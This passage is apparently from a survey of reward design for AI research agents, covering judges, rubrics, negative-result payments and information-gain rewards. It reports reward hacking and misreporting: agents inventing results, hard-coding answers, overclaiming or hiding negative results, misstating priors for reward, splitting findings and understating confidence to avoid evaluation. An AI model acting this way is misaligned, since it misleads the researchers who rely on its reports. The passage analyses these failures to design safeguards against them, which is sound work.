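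Developers could reward a research agent in the same way:

$$R = D(x)\,F.$$

Here $D(x)$ is a judge's score for design $x$, given before the run, and $F$ is 1 if the agent carried out the design as registered and 0 if it didn't. The formula doesn't include the result, so neither a lucky seed nor a negative result can change the reward. $D(x)$ plays the same role as EIG, but the judge reads the plan instead of computing probabilities, so it doesn't need a likelihood model. Developers can also ask a judge to rate the evidence after the run, whether or not it supports the hypothesis. This catches problems that can't be seen in the plan, such as a failed control, but it lets the judge see the result.

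### Running every experiment, whatever its rank

Kanke's rTaste applied much of this procedure to research agents, though as an evaluation and not as a training reward. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of four copies, and each time registered five experiments, with a statistic and a threshold for each. It then stated the probability that each experiment would meet its threshold and ranked the five. (A provider refused one set of requests, which left 415 experiments instead of 420.)

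A separate agent attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, which made it possible to check whether the agents were wrong to pass any over. Kanke then deleted the results and reran the code on a clean machine, and 403 of 407 reruns matched the original result on whether the experiment met its threshold. Three language models audited whether each experiment followed its registration, whether its evidence was valid, and how valuable it was. They judged 369 experiments sound.

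Only 135 of the sound experiments met their thresholds, and model reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20 percent of those. Half of the 234 that missed still produced informative evidence. A reward for meeting the threshold would therefore have gone to about 27 inconclusive experiments and excluded about 117 informative ones.

The agents also set their own thresholds, and did so very differently. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the bound of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while the other models usually required only the measured value to pass. If the data filter really adds one point and the agent trains five models per arm, for a standard error of 0.63 points, the measured gain will be above zero in 94 percent of such experiments, but the lower bound of its 95 percent confidence interval will be above zero in only 35 percent. In rTaste, the sound experiments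 of Astra and Sol met their thresholds 25 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Part of that difference may be because Astra and Sol also proposed less obvious experiments. Either way, an agent rewarded for meeting its own threshold would learn to set an easy one.

The agents forecast their results moderately well. Their average Brier score was 0.192, where lower is better, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster that used only the success rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the registrations, did about as well. The agents' advantage over it was 0.006, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero, so a reward for beating the copy's forecasts would have been close to zero.

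The agents' rankings were weaker. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38 percent of sets, compared with 20 percent expected from random picks. Picking whichever experiment the agent wrote down first would have worked about as well, and agents ranked that experiment first in 47 percent of sets. First choices also met their thresholds more often than last choices did (47 percent against 29), so the agents tended to favor experiments likely to succeed. Every experiment ran regardless of its rank, and an agent spending its own budget might choose more carefully.

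An experiment's soundness depended on which model wrote the code as well as on the designer. The auditors rejected 18 percent of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 implemented and 3 percent of those that GPT-6.1 Sol implemented. Rewarding soundness would therefore have lowered some designers' rewards because of mistakes in code they didn't write.

Kanke had no human ratings to check the models' judgments against. After the study was over, Kanke added the review that judged whether evidence was informative, using the same three models that had served as auditors.

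### Rubrics taken from published papers

A judge told only to rate a design can reward whatever sounds impressive. A rubric, or grading checklist, gives it specific criteria to check. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) built rubrics automatically from published papers and trained a model to write research plans that satisfied them.

A language model read each paper and wrote research goals based on the problems its authors had faced, each with a list of features a good plan would need. A second model filtered each list to ten items and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from accepted machine learning papers.

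The policy, a 30-billion-parameter model, saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan with the rubric in hand, which is easier than writing the plan without it. For each item, the grader looked for violations of seven general guidelines, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. The item counted only if it found none. GRPO then trained the policy on

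$$R = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \text{format penalty}.$$

Plans longer than 750 words received the penalty. Without a limit, plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan touches on more items and language models tend to favor long answers.

For each of 100 goals, three machine learning experts then compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote after. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time.

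| Question put to the experts | Trained plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The improvement in soundness is encouraging because the soundness question covered confounders, competing hypotheses and robust tests. The grader probably explains the loss of feasibility. The frozen copy rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used in training, rated them as less efficient. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged, and the plans began to fill with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' predictions about their outcomes are untested.

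Rubrics taken from papers also favor the papers' own solutions. In one example, the goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. One rubric item required a trial-and-error method modeled on how people learn tools, which was presumably the original paper's approach. A good plan that used a different method would lose the point. The experts still rated 84 percent of rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

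Averaging rubric items can also overrate a design that lacks an essential feature. Suppose a rubric for the data-filter task has four items: equal data in both arms, enough seeds to detect a one-point gain, a check that the filter is on, and a question that is still open. If every design includes the check, the controlled comparison A scores 1. The single-seed run B fails only on seeds and the retest C fails only on openness, so each scores 0.75. But B is expected to yield only about a twentieth as much information as A. Other strengths can't make up for a missing essential feature, so developers should make such items mandatory or multiply the scores instead of averaging them.

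### Judges trained on citations

Citations provide far more human judgments than expert ratings do. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) matched papers by field and date to make 720,341 pairs in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6 percent. The improvement also held for papers from the following year.

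A smaller judge of this kind then supplied the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. In each group of $G$ ideas, the judge compared every pair, and idea $i$ earned its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. This avoids having to score an idea in isolation, but the average reward in every group is one half, so eight hopeless ideas produce as strong a training signal as eight excellent ones.

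A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to the original model's 81.5 percent of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead trained the model using an ordinary judge with no citation training, the figure was 73.0 percent. Citation training therefore added 8.5 points, and most of the gain came from training against a language model's preferences. The team did not test any of the ideas by experiment.

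Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which is related to how informative it is but not the same. Without further training, the 30-billion-parameter judge also predicted which of two papers had received more online attention with 86.3 percent accuracy, and peer-review scores with 88.5 percent accuracy, so it had learned something that reviewers value too. But a title and abstract seldom show how many seeds an experiment used, and a well-cited topic can contain many weak experiments. Such a judge might help an agent choose a subject, but it has little basis for preferring A to B, because both study the same filter.

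### Paying for negative results

When thousands of agents share computing resources, someone has to decide which experiments to fund, and agents need a reason to report the ones that fail. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system that funds proposals instead of results. It organizes some ten thousand agents into labs, whose lead agents compete for credit, a compute budget measured in dollars. A human announces a call for proposals and its budget. The lead agents submit proposals or explain why they decline, and three model judges score each proposal on method, value and boldness. The best proposals receive credit before any work begins.

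A lab therefore loses no credit for a negative result, and a proposal to test someone else's claim can win funding whether or not the claim holds up. In early rounds, labs submitted about 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. One lab reported training a language model of the same quality with about 30 percent less compute, but the labs that tested the underlying claim disagreed, so the human opened a new call to settle the matter. The resulting papers included negative results and a failed prediction.

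This evidence shows that the scheme can run, but Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared it with other ways of organizing the same agents. Awarding funding based on proposals also makes agents compete at writing them, which takes very little effort. One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred. The system also records each agent's successes, and its designers have not decided whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success. If it doesn't, and judges see that record, agents will again be rewarded for favorable results through their reputations.

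Paying directly for negative results is risky because an agent can easily produce unlimited failures. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that a subsidy would encourage agents to generate meaningless experiments for the fees, or to report false failures that mislead rivals. They propose that anyone who registers a negative result for payment also deposit a stake, which they forfeit if an audit finds that the result was fabricated or generated just for the fee.

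How large the stake must be depends on the audits. Suppose a farmed result costs almost nothing to make, the stake is $k$ times the payment, and an audit exposes the result with probability $q$. Measured in units of the payment, the farmer's average profit is

$$(1-q) - qk,$$

which is negative only if $k > (1-q)/q$. If audits expose 80 percent of farmed results, a stake of a quarter of the payment is enough. If they expose 10 percent, the stake must be more than nine times the payment. At that level, audits that wrongly condemn 5 percent of honest results would cut an honest lab's average income from each result by half. Tomašev and colleagues also note that stakes favor wealthy institutions, which can afford to lock up money for longer.

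In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) proposes paying laboratories when their records are later used, rather than a fixed amount. Ding argues that a fixed payment would attract random failures and send most of the money to laboratories with the highest throughput. In the proposed network, a model can read restricted records from many laboratories and combine them into new hypotheses. When someone builds on such a hypothesis, the laboratories whose records were essential to it receive payment. A useless failure earns nothing because nobody uses it. Payments for a cluster of similar negative results stop at a cap, such as a multiple of the experiment's standard cost, and the records then become public.

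The arrangement also deals with an old problem in selling information. A buyer can't judge a negative result without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. Under Ding's scheme, the buyer sees only the hypothesis that the record led to. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a registry of encoded experimental settings, which would let an agent find out that someone had already run its experiment and then pay for the details.

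Both proposals are untested. Payment by use would be hard to adapt into a training reward because it arrives late and someone must work out which earlier record mattered. A reward for a whole project has the same problem. A negative result is often most useful when it stops someone from running an experiment, but an experiment that was never run leaves little evidence. Ding lists identifying decisive records as an unsolved problem.

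### How far to trust the judges

Language models tend to approve weak designs. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 research proposals by extracting the hypotheses and planned experiments from conference submissions and removing the results. They labeled proposals sound or unsound according to the reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out intermediate cases. Twelve models judged the proposals, once with a neutral prompt and once with a strict prompt to reject anything not clearly strong.

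| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, neutral | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, neutral | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, neutral | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 |

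For training, the last column matters most. If a judge approves sound designs with probability $b$ and unsound ones with probability $a$, a policy that produces a share $s$ of sound designs earns on average

$$a + s\,(b-a).$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a judge's general leniency does no harm by itself. The policy learns from the difference $b-a$, which the strict prompt slightly reduced on average. With GPT-5.4, the strict prompt reduced it to zero because the judge rejected everything, giving every rollout the same reward. Leniency does matter when choosing which experiments to run. If half of all proposals are sound, a proposal approved under the neutral prompt has only a 55 percent chance of being sound. Under the strict prompt, that chance rises to 65 percent, but the judge rejects nearly two thirds of the sound proposals.

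These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may judge better. Size alone did not remove the bias, since larger versions within one model family approved more of the unsound proposals as well as more of the sound ones. A system that consulted the literature still approved about 66 percent of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

The labels came from the scores of reviewers who had read the full papers, so they might reflect how the experiments turned out. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked experts to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. The models approved 64.8 percent of the proposals these experts called unsound. When the reviewers' scores were used to label the same 327 proposals, the models approved 65.3 percent of the unsound ones. The two rates are almost the same, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the bias.

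Knowing the result may still affect other judgments. Kanke's auditors saw each experiment's output before rating its value, and they ranked sound experiments higher if the experiments had met their thresholds. Kanke attributes this mostly to clearer evidence, which would be a legitimate reason, but a preference for success would produce much the same rankings. Developers can separate the two by recording the judge's view of the design before revealing the result. The 353 researchers who compared registered reports with ordinary papers rated eight criteria before they knew the outcome and the rest afterward.

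Related models also share preferences. In rTaste, an agent's ranking agreed more closely with judges from its own provider than with judges from others. A policy trained against a related judge could earn a high reward for matching their shared preferences. Using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Two of Kanke's three auditors had also proposed some of the experiments, and between them had implemented all of them. The finding that Astra and Sol proposed the least obvious experiments is more reliable than most, because it held for each of the three reviewers, including Grok 4.7, which had neither proposed nor implemented any.

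Judges can agree and still be wrong, so developers also need to test them on cases with known answers, which they can create by planting defects. Kanke had another model insert one known defect into copies of ten completed experiments, then sent the copies through the rerun and audit again. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. This result is good, but the test was very small, and the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The test also covered only one of the seven papers.

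Judges detect obvious defects more reliably than subtle ones. When Ho and colleagues planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. But with the same neutral prompt, the model approved 35 percent of the proposals that were already unsound. A planted defect that a developer can easily describe is probably easier to find than the flaws researchers introduce by accident, and much easier than those an agent learns to introduce because the judge misses them. Developers should therefore plant subtle defects as well as severe ones. They should also repeat the test during training, because the agent's experiments may be quite different a hundred steps after the judge first passed.

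## Why informativeness is hard to verify automatically

Anyone with the code and data can recompute a benchmark score. How informative an experiment was also depends on a prior, a hypothesis set and a likelihood, and no instrument measures those. Suppose a log file records a positive result from a controlled comparison like A. The same log file would result whether the experiment had an EIG of 0.53 bits because the observer began at even odds, 0.12 bits because the observer was already 95 percent sure, or 0.03 bits because the observer began at even odds but the comparison was really as unreliable as B.

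*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows the same gap in finished work. A reviewer re-ran the first drafts of five agent-written papers and reproduced the reported numbers each time, but four still needed major revision, mainly because of how they interpreted the results. One paper tested an adjustment where there was little to correct, so its null result was largely predictable.

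### Surprise and noise

Surprise can replace information gain as a reward without requiring a hypothesis set, but it also rewards noise. A model predicts each result, and the agent's reward is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual result. An agent rewarded this way keeps watching a television showing static because every frame is unpredictable, even though it learns nothing. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

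*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the model predicts as well as its information allows, its average surprise is the information gain plus the noise that EIG subtracts. A and B have equally uncertain results, so each yields one bit of surprise, but noise accounts for 0.47 bits of it in A and 0.97 in B. An agent rewarded for surprise could score much higher by printing a random four-digit number with each result, which adds 13.3 bits of surprise and no information.

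*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) illustrates the problem with a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same 200-pixel pattern, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. A model can learn to predict the left half, but its error on the right never falls below about 7.07, however long it trains. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore has an incentive to stay on the right.

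Better training would not fix this. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows why by working out which policies maximize each reward exactly. In the paper's main example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the machine's display. Play doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on, showing digits and random colors. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Both choices earn two bits of surprise at startup, but in play mode the display then earns another bit at every second step. Every policy that maximizes discounted surprise therefore skips the inspection.

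An agent rewarded for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions, gains nothing from watching static, because static never becomes more predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) measures this progress with two networks. One predicts what will happen, and the other predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that earlier error minus the current one, which the paper proves is zero when there is nothing to learn and otherwise rises with information gain.

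Measuring progress this way means updating a model after every observation. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a model that learns from its context could replace these updates. The reward would compare how well the model predicts later results with and without the current result in its context. This does not work in general, because for any reward built from a finite number of such predictions, there is an environment where the average reward differs from the information gain. One source of error is that a result can directly affect the next one. If an agent continues training from a lucky checkpoint, the lucky score helps to predict the next score, and the reward counts this as learning. This error disappears when each result depends only on the experiment's design and the underlying truth, as when the agent trains every model from scratch. As the series of such experiments gets longer,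 the reward approaches the true information gain.

EIG itself avoids the noisy-television problem only if its noise term is accurate. For the data filter, developers can measure the noise by training the unmodified baseline with several seeds. They should also choose the agent's prediction targets. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) points out that when the environment supplies no targets, something has to generate them, and an agent that generates its own can choose easy ones.

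### Beliefs that only the agent can report

King says one advantage of automating science is that nature does not try to deceive the scientist. However, a research agent might try to deceive the scientist if its reward depends on what it says it believed.

Suppose the agent states its prior, runs A and states its posterior, and a much larger replication later reveals the truth. Its reward is the rise in the log probability that it gave to the truth. If its real prior is $q$, its reported prior is $r$ and its posterior is honest, the average reward is

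$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathrm{EIG} + D(q \,\|\, r),$$

where $D(q\,\|\,r)$ is the divergence of the real prior from the reported one. This extra term is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. The logarithmic score makes honesty the best policy for a forecast, but here the prior's score enters with a minus sign, so honesty becomes the worst policy.

| Reported prior that the filter works (real prior 50%) | Average reward after running A (bits) | Average reward with no experiment (bits) |
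|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.27 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 2.86 | 2.33 |

In the last column, the agent only corrects its own false prior. An agent that reports 1 percent and runs no experiment earns over four times the reward of an honest agent that runs the controlled comparison.

A prior $r_0$ that developers fix in advance removes this incentive. The reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(\theta^* \mid y)] - \mathbb{E}[\log_2 r_0(\theta^*)],$$

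and the agent's report affects only the first term. That term is an ordinary logarithmic score, so the agent does best by stating its posterior honestly. It can still look for questions on which $r_0$ is badly wrong, as it can with any reference forecaster.

If nobody ever learns the truth, fixing the prior is not enough, because the agent can still exaggerate its posterior. Developers could have a separate, frozen model compute both the prior and the posterior from the experiment's records. Using agreement among a model's own answers in place of truth is riskier. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) warns that when those answers serve as the target, an answer can earn reward just because many rollouts converge on it.

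There is little evidence from training on exactly this incentive. The closest case is in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a model trained on a Brier-type reward answered some questions with "Unknown" or "No information" and gave these answers zero confidence. Under a plain Brier reward, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum reward. These examples were hand-picked, and some questions lacked the sources needed to answer them, so giving up may sometimes have been right.

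An agent may also have an incentive to appear less capable. *The Confidence Game* (2026) presents a mathematical model of repeated delegation in which an agent may overstate or understate its uncertainty, depending on how much it values later rounds and what the user already believes. By reporting low confidence, the agent can lead the user to do the task instead, which leaves no evidence about the agent's ability. A research agent could similarly declare a hypothesis not worth testing, and the experiment that could contradict it would not be run.

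### Splitting one finding into several

Even when an agent reports its beliefs honestly, some measures of belief change give it a higher reward for learning less. Viteri and colleagues give an example with sixteen equally likely worlds, each identified by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only three, one at a time. They compare four rewards for moving from belief $q$ to belief $p$: the information reward $\sum p\log_2(p/q)$, the Brier reward $\sum(p-q)^2$, the Hellinger reward $\sum(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ and the absolute reward $\sum|p-q|$.

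| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards measure how far the belief moves. A single step earns at most 2 on either, so several small steps can earn more in total than one large one. DeGroot showed that expected information adds up across steps. This result applies to the information and Brier rewards, so splitting a finding into steps does not change their total on average.

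A research agent could exploit this by changing only how it reports its results. Suppose it runs the single-seed comparison B twice, starting from even odds. Under the absolute reward, it earns 0.20 on average if it reports the two results together and 0.39 if it reports them separately, because it also receives a reward when the second result cancels the first. Under the information reward, it earns 0.057 bits either way.

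Viteri and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They say that one policy explores at least as well as another if someone holding its records could imitate the other policy's records to any desired accuracy, given enough time to collect them. The imitation has to work in every possible world, without knowledge of which world is real. If the reverse is not possible, the first policy explores strictly better. This extends Blackwell's comparison from single experiments to whole policies. Let $\beta_t$ be the belief after $t$ steps, and let $\Psi$ be a score for beliefs. The total reward is

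$$J_\Psi(\pi) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\Psi(\beta_t)] - \Psi(\beta_0).$$

By the theorem, a policy that explores strictly better always earns a strictly higher $J_\Psi$ if there are finitely many worlds, actions and observations, the prior gives every world a nonzero probability, and $\Psi$ is continuous and strictly convex. Negative entropy and the sum of squared probabilities both meet the conditions on $\Psi$, and they produce the information and Brier rewards. The chance of guessing right is convex but not strictly convex, so the corresponding measure gave the retest C no credit earlier. In practice, the condition on the prior is probably the easiest to violate, because any hypothesis missing from the set has probability zero. The policy trained only on mammals illustrates the possible effect.

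The alarm shows why the number of worlds has to be finite. It could ring at any of infinitely many times, or never. Viteri and colleagues chose a prior under which the total uncertainty is two bits. An agent that skips the inspection and listens forever eventually resolves all of it on average, so its undiscounted information reward equals an inspecting agent's. But after any finite period of silence, the listening agent cannot rule out that the alarm will ring later, while the inspecting agent has known since startup whether it will. With any discount or fixed deadline, inspection again earns the higher information reward. Research projects have deadlines, so this failure should matter less in practice than that of the Hellinger and absolute rewards, which persists under mild discounting.

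Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that ranks policies correctly even with infinitely many worlds, but no algorithm can compute it for every policy. A policy could wait while it simulates a computer program, then press a button revealing the unknown fact only if the program halts. A correct score for this policy must be higher if the program halts than if it never does. An algorithm that computed such scores would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Scores for short, finite experiments can still be computed.

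### Bits about the wrong thing

Suppose the hypothesis set includes which of 1,024 training documents is the longest. Looking this up yields 10 bits, nineteen times as many as controlled comparison A, and requires no model training. The answer is accurate, but no decision about the filter depends on it.

Viteri and colleagues' comparison of policies does not exclude such questions. If one policy's records can imitate another's with error $\varepsilon$, then relying on the imitation lowers the payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This guarantee is strong, but it covers every possible decision, including ones nobody will ever face.

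The best remedy is to reward the value of information, which is zero for the document lookup. But He and colleagues, who compared two runs of an agent in DiscoverPhysics, argue that researchers often cannot reliably specify the payoffs needed to calculate it. Counting only hypotheses about the research question is simpler, but it can exclude useful checks, such as whether the filter is on.

As a compromise, developers could have the agent register what it will do after each possible result, and withhold the reward if the plans are all the same. Before running B, an agent choosing between the filter and the reliable alternative would have to write that it will develop the filter either way, so it would get no reward for B. Developers would also have to check that the agent follows its plan, because otherwise it could invent a difference between the plans to get the reward.

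### Negative results from broken experiments

Suppose a bug leaves the filter off in one out of five runs of A. A positive result then raises confidence in the filter from 50 to 88 percent, almost the 90 percent that a reliable pipeline would justify. A negative result lowers it to 22 percent instead of 10. The possible bug therefore weakens negative results much more than positive ones, so a system that rewards both has to check the negative ones especially carefully.

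Experimenters can check for this bug with a positive control, a treatment they already know has an effect, run through the same pipeline. The agent could replace the filter's rule with one that discards most of the good text and should clearly lower the score. Suppose the drop appears 90 percent of the time when the switch works and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. Seeing the drop then reduces the probability of the bug from 20 percent to 3 percent, and a negative result from A lowers confidence in the filter to 12 percent. The control has to use the same switch because otherwise it doesn't test whether the switch works.

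A negative control is a treatment that should have no effect. One agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* planned such controls for a study of embeddings (numerical representations of data). It shuffled the embeddings and changed the random seeds. These changes moved the results as much as the real embeddings did, but the agent still reported an improvement from the embeddings in its draft's abstract, ignoring a rule it had written before seeing the results. After review, it conceded that it had not established any gain. Controls are of little use if the agent can ignore them, so the reward program should apply the rule itself.

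A power check estimates how likely an experiment is to detect the smallest effect that matters. Developers could count a null result as negative only if that chance is at least 80 percent, which required sixteen models per arm in the earlier example. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) lists bugs, omitted control conditions and very small sample sizes among the reasons agents miss known findings.

Agents also mistake crashes for evidence against a method. In a case from *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent's code ran out of memory, and the agent concluded that its method did not scale. The cause was an unnecessary large matrix in the code, and once that was replaced, the method clearly beat the baseline. The guide's rule is to fix the fault and rerun the experiment before rejecting the idea.

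Rerunning the original code can expose made-up numbers, but it also reproduces any bug. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to search for the best setting of a quantum error-correction code. Its program contained a real search, but the search was off by default and the program returned a hard-coded answer instead. A rerun would return the same answer. Faults can also lie outside the agent's code. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific tools and found 91 failures that neither the agent nor the user would notice. Most arose in the interfaces to the tools and could pass into results that looked valid. To catch such faults, someone has to inspect which code ran or independently rewrite the experiment.

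Early agents often made up results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten machine learning projects. In eight, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. It tended to do this after its code failed, even when instructed not to. Later papers often cite this 80 percent figure, but it comes from only ten tasks and one model from early 2025.

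Fei and colleagues provide a much larger and more recent test. They gave eight agents 100 research tasks each and had a judge agent inspect the code, logs and reports. Invented results appeared in 3 of the 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of those by Qwen3.7-Max. Other problems were common in every system:

| Failure | Share of 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Agent found a critical flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
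| Report overclaimed or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Code did not match the described method | 72.1% |
| Validation could not have failed | 69.0% |
| Experiment did not test its stated hypothesis | 52.5% |

On 50 runs that experts had also labeled, about 15 percent of the failures the judge flagged were ones the experts had not marked. Even if the judge is wrong that often, these failures would not be rare. Fei and colleagues argue that stronger models are unlikely to remove unsupported claims, because the contradicting evidence is usually already in the agent's own files and nothing requires the agent to compare its claims with it. Requiring that comparison before the report goes out would be a fairly simple remedy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a system that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification. The gap closed only after its developers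 added mandatory checks.

Agents can also settle on a negative result too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents gave up marketable claims in favor of negative ones, although seven of eleven people had expected them to cherry-pick favorable results. Some collaborators thought the agents had done this too early and compared it to gaming a reward. These agents had no reward for negative results, and training with one would presumably strengthen the tendency.

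*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a dilemma in which rewarding only positive findings may produce false progress, but rewarding negative findings as well dilutes the training signal. Under GRPO, a group provides no signal if every finished run in it earns the same reward. Validity checks restore a difference between rollouts because a sound null result then earns more than an invalid one.

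### One instruction, many experiments

An instruction such as "test whether the filter helps" permits either A or B. If the agent that carries it out is equally likely to choose either, the instruction has an average EIG of 0.28 bits, but neither experiment has that value. The reward for writing the instruction therefore depends on which experiment another agent chooses.

Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, score an instruction by considering all the designs it permits. They created 30 simulated research problems about which of six components explains an improvement in a model. A design specifies which components to remove and how many seeds to run, which gives 693 possible designs per problem. If $R$ is the set of designs that an instruction permits, its score is

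$$Q = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{d\in R}\mathbf{1}[C(d)\le B]\,\mathrm{EIG}(d)/C(d)}{\max_{d:\,C(d)\le B}\,\mathrm{EIG}(d)/C(d)},$$

where $C(d)$ is the cost of design $d$ and $B$ is the budget. Designs over the budget count as zero, and a score of 1 matches the best affordable design.

Models scored 13 percent when they gave only the name of an action, and 25 percent when they also named the component to investigate. With complete designs, DeepSeek at low reasoning effort scored 77 percent, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored between 53 and 61 percent. Also asking for a prediction did not raise scores.

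Part of the gap comes from the setup. The scoring program filled in the same four default designs for every bare action name, and an experienced researcher would probably have chosen better ones. Nobody ran the experiments, so the scores reflect only simulated information. Even so, developers should require the treatment, controls, number of seeds and success criterion before they score a design.

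Even a complete design can be programmed in different ways. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared independent programs for the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. Programs selected for high scores beat fresh implementations of the same idea by about 0.4 points of accuracy, although in one analysis nearly all of the difference depended on a single task. A high score may therefore reflect the particular program more than the idea. They calculate that a new implementation is worth more than a second seed unless it takes roughly ten or more times the resources.

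### Steering signals and protected validation

If no automatic measure of information is fully reliable, developers can limit what they use one for. He and colleagues borrow this approach from fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds altered inputs to other software to find bugs. Most inputs reveal no bugs, so the fuzzer tracks which parts of the software each input reaches, called coverage, and builds on inputs that reach new parts. Coverage only guides this search, and a separate detector checks whether a bug has occurred.

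He and colleagues set three requirements for a research signal comparable to coverage in fuzzing. It should be easy to compute and informative for every candidate, correlate with genuine progress, and stay reliable when an agent optimizes it. A reward for surprise fails the last requirement because an agent can collect it by watching random noise, which is known as the noisy television problem. Full information gain does not easily meet the first, because it requires an explicit prior, likelihood, range of designs and utility. Even coverage is imperfect, since it correlates with finding bugs across many programs, but the fuzzer with the most coverage does not always find the most bugs.

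Since any such signal can mislead, He and colleagues use it only to choose the next experiment. A result counts as a discovery only if it passes protected validation, which relies on evidence such as a hidden test, a replication or an independent review. The agent learns the verdict but never sees a score or rubric that it could optimize. Even the verdicts reveal a little information, however. If each of twenty worthless candidates has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass, so the standard for passing must rise with the number of attempts.

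He et al. answer six objections. The first is that their proposal is Bayesian experimental design under another name. They reply that Bayesian design is the right choice when its model is credible, and that their proposal is for problems where it is not. They distinguish the proposal from novelty search, which rewards unusual behavior, because coverage records what a run did and needs no description of the goal. To those who would rather generate more candidates than improve the feedback, they cite evidence that the number of problems solved by repeated sampling grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. They accept that research has no perfect test of truth, and note that fuzzers also work with imperfect detectors. For open-ended research, where the space to explore keeps changing, they restrict the proposal to a declared problem and let the coverage record grow.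 They leave aside creative leaps that redefine a problem.

These replies justify separating the two roles, but they don't supply the signal. A fuzzer can measure coverage directly from the running software, but He and colleagues leave open what the equivalent would be in research. Their agent in DiscoverPhysics benefited from two measurements, its law's misfit and the range of conditions it had explored. Both would be easy to exploit as rewards, since an agent could reduce the misfit by making the law needlessly complex and widen the range by choosing pointless extreme settings. The proposed tests of whether any signal predicts validated discoveries have not yet been run.

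### Experiments designed to break a claim

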